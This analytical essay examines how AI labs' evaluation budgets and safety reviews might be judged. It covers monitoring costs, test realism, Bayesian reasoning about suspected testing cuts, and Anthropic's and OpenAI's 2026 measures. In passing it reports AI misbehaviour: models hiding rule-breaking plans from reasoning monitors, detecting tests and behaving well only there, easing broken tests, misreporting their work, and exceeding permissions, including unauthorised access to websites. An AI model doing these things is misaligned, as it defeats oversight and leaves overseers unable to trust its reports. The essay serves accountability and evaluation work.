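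OpenAI responded by adding AI systems to monitor its agents during testing. This raises the cost of each run, because the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. It may be well worth the money, because software can watch every run. However, OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about one of the main methods, which is to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Some early research suggests that a model may leave a plan to break rules out of that reasoning. The monitor is another automated judge, so outsiders need to know how often it misses problems and who reads its warnings.

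### What real tests cost

Each run is probably getting more expensive for the models that need the most testing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

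These findings are compatible because the best models use far more computing on each task. In an example from the paper, the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the total cost rises tenfold. A developer that says testing has become cheaper may be right about a model as capable as last year's but wrong about its newest one.

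The range of three to 18 is wide, and the paper's samples included only five to seven record-setting models for each test. The tests also measured skill in science, mathematics and programming, not how dangerous a model is. The average cost of running one programming test, SWE-bench Verified, stayed roughly constant, but the cost for some models rose to thousands of dollars.

More recent papers give costs for longer tests, in which an agent may work for an hour or more. *Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents can turn videos into interactive simulations, and *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to test how agents adapt. *EarlyEval* (2026), which studies how to stop tests early, collects the costs of several software tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also gives a typical cost for SWE-bench Verified.

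| Source | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Video2World* | One task with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5 | About $14 |
| *Video2World* | One task with GPT-6 Astra | About $6 |
| *FutureSim* | One simulation with DeepSeek V4 Pro | About $50 |
| *FutureSim* | One simulation with Qwen3.6 Plus | About $150 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | SWE-bench Verified, all tasks once | $163 (median) |
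| *EarlyEval* | SWE-bench Multimodal, all tasks once, with the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 |

The invented $5 a run is therefore realistic for a short agent task and low for a long one. At $14 a run, 200,000 runs would cost $2.8 million. Developers probably pay less than these prices, because they don't charge themselves a profit margin for using their own models.

Costs also vary widely within a single test. In *Video2World*, GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score and cost less than half as much per task as the two Claude models. On SWE-bench Verified, a single task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it, so a developer's testing bill may fall only because it switched to simpler software.

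Some costs don't fall when a developer automates its runs. A human comparison still needs paid humans, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did. Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, he would need to buy such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

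Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run, at least as much as the 200,000 runs in the example. They might not stay useful for long, because a flaw loses much of its value for testing once its details become public and models can learn them in training. A $1 million test costs $100,000 per model if it remains useful for ten models, but $500,000 per model if it remains useful for two. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search the internet for new flaws. That might reduce the price, but someone would still have to check that the flaws were real and decide what to do about the companies whose software contained them.

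### Errors that remain however many runs there are

More runs reduce errors due to chance, but they don't help if the test itself is wrong. Researchers at Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, one of the leaderboard's tests, when they gave it different agent software. Its score improved further when they corrected a few grading errors by hand, and they declared the test solved. Repeating the original setup would not have corrected the score.

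The models that conduct the tests make mistakes too. When Anthropic used Gemini 2.5 Pro as Petri's auditor, it mistook itself for the model being tested about 10% of the time, and it made at least one faulty tool call in about 30% of transcripts. A developer should count such runs as failures of the test. If it counts them as good behaviour by the tested model, a less reliable auditor will make every model look safer.

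Running a saturated test more times doesn't make it more informative. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the test. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is still a warning, but a saturated test can't show whether a model has reached the next threshold. Such a test is often the cheapest to run because it is already set up. A developer that spent a large evaluation budget on hundreds of thousands of runs of old, easy tests would learn very little.

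Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because automated tests may contain clues that people wouldn't leave. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditor with real conversations and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked almost six times as many questions per message.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The test will find misbehaviour in about 0.1% of runs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.04% to 0.16% with 10,000 runs, and 0.09% to 0.11% with 200,000. Both intervals are far below the true rate of 1%, but the larger test, which costs more, will look more trustworthy because its interval is narrower.

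Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, along with more realistic versions of the original scenarios. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic could count only cases in which a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested, so it doesn't know how much unstated awareness fell.

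To make the scenarios less obvious, Anthropic had hidden the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, but some models then failed to notice them. A model that never notices the opportunity gets a good score even though the test hasn't shown how it would respond. Developers should report how often the model noticed the opportunity, as well as how often it took it.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. The rate at which its coding audits passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, still well under half. The tested models cheated about as often as before, which is some evidence that the less realistic audits had not badly distorted this result.

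*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a less successful attempt, using a generator whose individual messages were hard to distinguish from those of real users. Giving the generator to a Petri auditor did not make the audits as a whole more realistic. Realism still takes much specialist work, so a developer that reports the savings from automation should include the cost of keeping its tests realistic.

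A developer has a more direct conflict of interest if it uses a new model to build or repair the tests that the same model will take. This is tempting when a test breaks a few days before release and the new model is the best available at coding. Even without intending to deceive, the model might fix the broken test by making it too easy, and a hurried engineer might accept the change because the error message is gone. A system card that reports this practice should identify what the model changed and who checked it. The developer could also use an older model to make the repair, or run the repaired test on a model whose results it already knows.

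### Figures that would support the claim

A developer that says automation has made up for a shorter testing window could support the claim with four kinds of figures. Continuing the invented example of 200,000 runs, it might publish this:

| | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 400 different scenarios, each run 500 times; 30 are new since the last model |
| Error rates | The judge missed 15% of 200 transcripts known to be bad and flagged 0.9% of harmless ones |
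| Human review | People read 24% of flagged transcripts and 300 unflagged ones |
| Agreement with experts | Slower expert tests reached the same conclusion in 18 of 20 cases |

The share of bad transcripts that an automated judge catches and the share of flagged transcripts that people read are much more useful together than separately. If the judge catches 85% of bad transcripts and people read a random 24% of what it flags, they see only about 20% of the bad ones. A developer that published only the first figure would make its review process look far more thorough than it is.

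Reading the 300 unflagged transcripts is a way to check for bad ones the judge missed. If they are a random sample and none of them is bad, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of unflagged transcripts are bad, which could still be almost 2,000 of the 198,000. Reading the sample would take 100 hours at 20 minutes per transcript, so a developer under time pressure has a reason to skip it.

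The direction of the two disagreements between the automated tests and the experts matters more than their 90% agreement. The tests may systematically understate danger if the experts found a more dangerous capability both times, but they may just overstate it if the experts found less danger both times. Outsiders should also check how the developer chose the 20 cases, because tests and experts easily agree on models that are obviously harmless.

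Costs should appear alongside these figures. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the price of their tests and the resources they use, since a better score may simply reflect more spending. Chan and colleagues ask whether people's ability to oversee AI research in general can keep up as it accelerates, and the review rate would also help answer that question. If a developer's runs grew tenfold in a year while its review hours only doubled, a falling review rate would show this.

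The most direct check would be to test one model both ways. Suppose a developer has replaced an eight-week evaluation with a two-week automated one. It could run the short version, record its conclusions, and then give a separate team the full eight weeks with the same model. Choosing a model that is already in use would avoid delaying a release. A list of what the team found and the automated evaluation missed would be better evidence than any number of runs.

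## Combining the evidence about a suspected cut or a claimed increase

Outsiders can't run that comparison. They usually have several weak signs instead, such as a short access period for one tester or a late system card, and have to decide how much these prove together. Considering the signs in a fixed order helps, because people who already suspect a cut can interpret almost any sign as evidence of one.

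### Six steps

1. State the exact claim. Nobody can check whether a company is "cutting corners", but its records would show whether staff spent fewer hours testing one model than another.
2. Choose the baseline model before looking at the numbers, and pick one of similar importance.
3. List the signs, including any that point the other way.
4. Estimate how likely each sign would be if there had been a cut, and how likely if there hadn't.
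5. Look for signs with a common cause, and don't count them as separate evidence.
6. State the resulting confidence and the missing record that would change it most.

The fourth step does most of the work. A sign that is equally likely with and without a cut is worthless as evidence, however alarming it sounds. The calculation uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a cut ÷ chance of the sign without one)

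Suppose the claim is that a developer's own staff did less testing on its new model than on its previous one. An outsider starts by giving this a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The outsider then learns that external evaluators had only a short testing window, which seems three times as likely if there was a cut. The odds become 3 to 3, or 50%. The system card also comes out late, which seems twice as likely if there was a cut. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

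But one fixed launch date could explain both signs. A developer in a hurry might give outsiders less time and finish the paperwork late, whether or not its own staff did less testing. The late card would then add almost nothing to what the short window had already suggested. The difference is easier to see with 400 invented releases, a quarter of which involved a cut:

| | Releases with a cut | Releases without a cut | Chance of a cut |
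|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Short external window | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Short window and late card, independent | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Short window and late card, same deadline | 48 | 45 | 52% |

In the last row, a late card follows most short windows in both columns, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

A good test of whether two signs share a cause is whether learning of one would have made the other unsurprising. If testers had six days and then complained to a reporter about it, the short testing period and the complaint count as one sign. Several newspapers repeating one leak, as happened with the report on o3, also count as one sign.

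The answer also depends on the starting point. Someone who initially put the chance of a cut at 10% would reach only 40% after seeing both signs, even if the signs were independent. If the short window could be anywhere from 1.5 to five times as likely with a cut as without one, the 67% becomes a range from 50% to 77%. Nobody knows these ratios precisely, so a range is more honest than a single figure. Writing the ratios down is useful mainly because someone who disagrees can say which one they think is wrong.

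A fair conclusion in this example might be that a cut is about as likely as not, and that knowing the staff hours spent on each model would settle the question.

### False alarms

Some ordinary events look much like a cut from outside:

| What happened | What outsiders see | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model was a minor update | A short window and few new tests | Whether its abilities rose much |
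| Staff had already tested earlier checkpoints | A short window for the final version | When testing of each version began |
| Staff reused tests and human baselines | Less spending and fewer staff hours | Whether the old tests are still hard enough |

The calculation should include these explanations, because they determine how often a sign appears without a cut. In the example, 20% of releases without a cut had a short window. If the developer had recently been releasing mostly minor updates, that figure might be 40%. A short window would then be only 1.5 times as likely with a cut as without one, and it would raise the chance of a cut from 25% to 33% instead of 50%.

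A developer can also reduce its testing for safety reasons. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. This was a reasonable precaution after Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during tests, but it still reduced testing. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic later ran the same tests in a safer form.

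### Cuts that leave no outward sign

The more worrying cuts may be the ones outsiders cannot detect. If a team cuts its elicitation time from three weeks to three days, the system card can still list the same tests with the same number of runs, and the only visible difference may be a lower score.

Reading fewer transcripts is just as easy to hide. If staff used to read 500 and now read 50, they will probably find fewer broken tests and fewer cases of cheating, so the results may even look cleaner. A developer can also stop following up on odd results. If testers notice one two days before release and nobody has time to investigate, the company can truthfully report that its tests found no clear evidence of a problem.

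Finding no signs of a cut is less reassuring if some cuts are invisible to outsiders. Suppose 80% of visible cuts and 20% of normal releases produce at least one sign. If every cut were visible, finding no signs would lower the chance of a cut from 25% to 8%. But if half of all cuts were invisible, and so produced signs no more often than a normal release, the chance would fall only to 17%. Collecting more of the same public evidence wouldn't help much. An outsider would need to know how many hours were spent on elicitation, how many transcripts people read, and which questions were still open on release day.

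### Anthropic's delay and staff transfers

Announced increases need the same treatment. In his second essay on slowing AI development, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the laws he proposed.

Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS) reports that the start of pre-training moved from November to January, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Smaller research projects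 continued.

This delays training but doesn't by itself lengthen testing, because staff can't test the finished model until long after pre-training begins. It could even shorten testing. If a developer planned 16 weeks of training followed by eight weeks of testing, but started six weeks late and kept its release date, only two weeks would remain for testing. Anthropic may well move its release date too, but outsiders should check before counting the delay as extra evaluation.

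The staff transfers could add to evaluation more directly. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is a serious commitment of people, but the announcement doesn't show how many of them will test models. A developer with 30 evaluators that moved 100 people into safety would increase its testing staff by 17% if five of them became evaluators, and by 167% if 50 did.

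Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives researchers time to examine the model, and that they can still use it for safety and security research once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

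Of the three measures, the wait comes closest to a promise about testing time, because it guarantees an interval between the end of training and one important decision, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the interval for testing. The wait lasts 14 days, which contain ten working days, half the period that the EU's code of practice gives as an example for evaluating a model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14-day wait.

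Some of the less prominent measures concern evaluation more clearly. Mathur reports that before adopting major new training methods, Anthropic assesses their safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting models. According to IANS, Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards. If so, unfinished tests and unmet standards affected the company's decisions, though outsiders still don't know how much testing it did.

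### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's safety reviews

OpenAI's clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it decided not to release. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September 2026, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (AP, 2026).

thezvi quotes a fuller explanation that Jain gave the Wall Street Journal. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train new versions from the same underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement.

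This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, something outsiders rarely get to see. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had increased its evaluation budget. A worse model is more likely to fail a test, so OpenAI could have reached the same decision with the tests and staff it already had. To show an increase, OpenAI would have to publish how much work went into testing GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor.

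On the day of that announcement, OpenAI also published guidelines for its training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument about how risky something is. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for them. According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines include alignment tests, worst-case stress tests and approval by senior leaders.

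On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account of the safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI tests a model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored before staff can use it in their ordinary work. Some of these tests replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model would behave.

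Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and uses automated attacks to check the model's defences. Staff also review the monitors' warnings from internal use. Outside organisations test the most capable models.

These are safety evaluations, and a review before internal use can catch problems that a test just before release would miss. But a list of reviews doesn't show how thorough they are. OpenAI's account includes a limit of 35 seconds for stopping a research model's output, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention a minimum time for a review. It also reports that the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, so the group might not examine all of them.

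It is also unclear how much of this is new. OpenAI's 2025 framework already gave the advisory group a role in decisions about safeguards, and the GPT-6 Astra card had described alignment tests that could block internal use. Much of the rest of the November account concerns isolated training environments and constant monitoring, which are valuable but not safety evaluation.

OpenAI's 25% figure for its security effort shows why the exact claim matters. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a third version, from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects. Those projects could involve more or less than a quarter of the engineers.

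### Who could check each promise

Outsiders can confirm surprisingly little of this. The table separates what is visible from outside from what an embedded evaluator would need to see.

| Promise or decision | What an outsider can confirm | What an embedded evaluator could check | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks | That its prospectus also disclosed a delay | The original schedule and the actual start | Mostly security and alignment |
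| Anthropic waits 14 days | Nothing directly | When training ended and which projects used the model | A limit on use that leaves time for evaluation |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff | Perhaps a few changed job titles | Their new tasks and how long they stay | Several kinds of safety work; evaluation's share is unknown |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | That the model didn't come out | The test results and who acted on them | Evaluation |
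| OpenAI reviews each stage | The system card published at the end | Review dates, staff hours and rejected requests | Evaluation, containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI documents safety before continuing training | That it published guidelines | Whether the documents existed before training continued | Evaluation and other safety work |

An evaluator who sees the records may not be able to publish them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says that METR's staff spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If an evaluator's confirmation of the 14-day wait were redacted in the same way, readers might learn the conclusion without the dates behind it.

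The risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require may not solve this either. thezvi supports them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. A requirement to state dates and staff hours would be harder to satisfy with vague language, particularly if an auditor could check the figures against internal records.

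### Commercial explanations

Tech Trenches makes the commercial case against Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. It also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a share offering, and its shares began trading 11 days before the essay appeared.

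The post also points out that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying pre-training of a new model by more than a month to protect the model against theft. This is almost certainly the same delay, so an outsider who counted the prospectus and the essay as two increases in caution would be counting one delay twice.

But the prospectus also helps Anthropic's case. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic had warned investors about the delay before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety.

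The argument from timing is weaker. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI keep appearing near product launches and financial events, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The post lists four such events that autumn: the two model releases, the public prospectus and the start of trading. Of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November, 79 fell within two weeks of at least one of these events, so warnings published on random dates would usually have fallen near one too.

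A stronger commercial explanation is that the proposed law could benefit Anthropic. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford mandatory testing and long waits more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. That gives Anthropic a reason to show that such rules are workable, but it would have the same reason if it sincerely believed they were necessary.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product. According to thezvi, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

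OpenAI was also under political pressure. AP notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. By the time OpenAI published its November account, California had sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, ITPro reports. A company under that pressure has good reason to publicise its safety reviews, whether or not they have become more thorough.

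### Evidence that the delays are costly

A promise is more believable if keeping it requires the developer to give something up. According to Mathur, Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

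KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to three times. Across that range, stopping completely for six weeks would lose roughly as much progress as stopping for eight to 18 weeks a year earlier. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects and released other models.

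OpenAI made a similar claim about its halt after the security incident of 20 September, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). It said that suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, since rivals could keep working, but OpenAI gave no figure for the loss. The halt was a safety measure, but it also meant less testing of those models for 11 days.

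A six-week delay costs Anthropic the same amount whether its staff spend the time testing models or repairing servers. Cost is therefore better evidence that a company made a real sacrifice than that it did more testing.

### Judging a claimed increase

The same calculation works for a claimed increase, such as the claim that Anthropic's staff will spend more hours on safety evaluation in January 2027 than in October 2026. Someone with no view either way might start at 50%. The transfer of more than 100 people into safety seems perhaps twice as likely if evaluation is growing as it would be if the company is mainly improving its security. That would raise the chance to 67%. A sceptic who thought most of the transfers would go to security might use a ratio of 1.2, which gives 55%.

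The training delay should hardly change either figure, because it comes from the same decision to raise safety standards. The earlier disclosure of that delay in the prospectus should hardly change them either. The 14-day wait is slightly more informative, since it at least creates time for testing.

An increase in evaluation at Anthropic is therefore somewhat more likely than not. The most useful missing record is a list of the transferred employees' current jobs. Even a real increase might not be enough, because the models now in development probably need more testing. Exame relays an Axios report, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI are more capable than any released so far and have been harder to control in internal tests.
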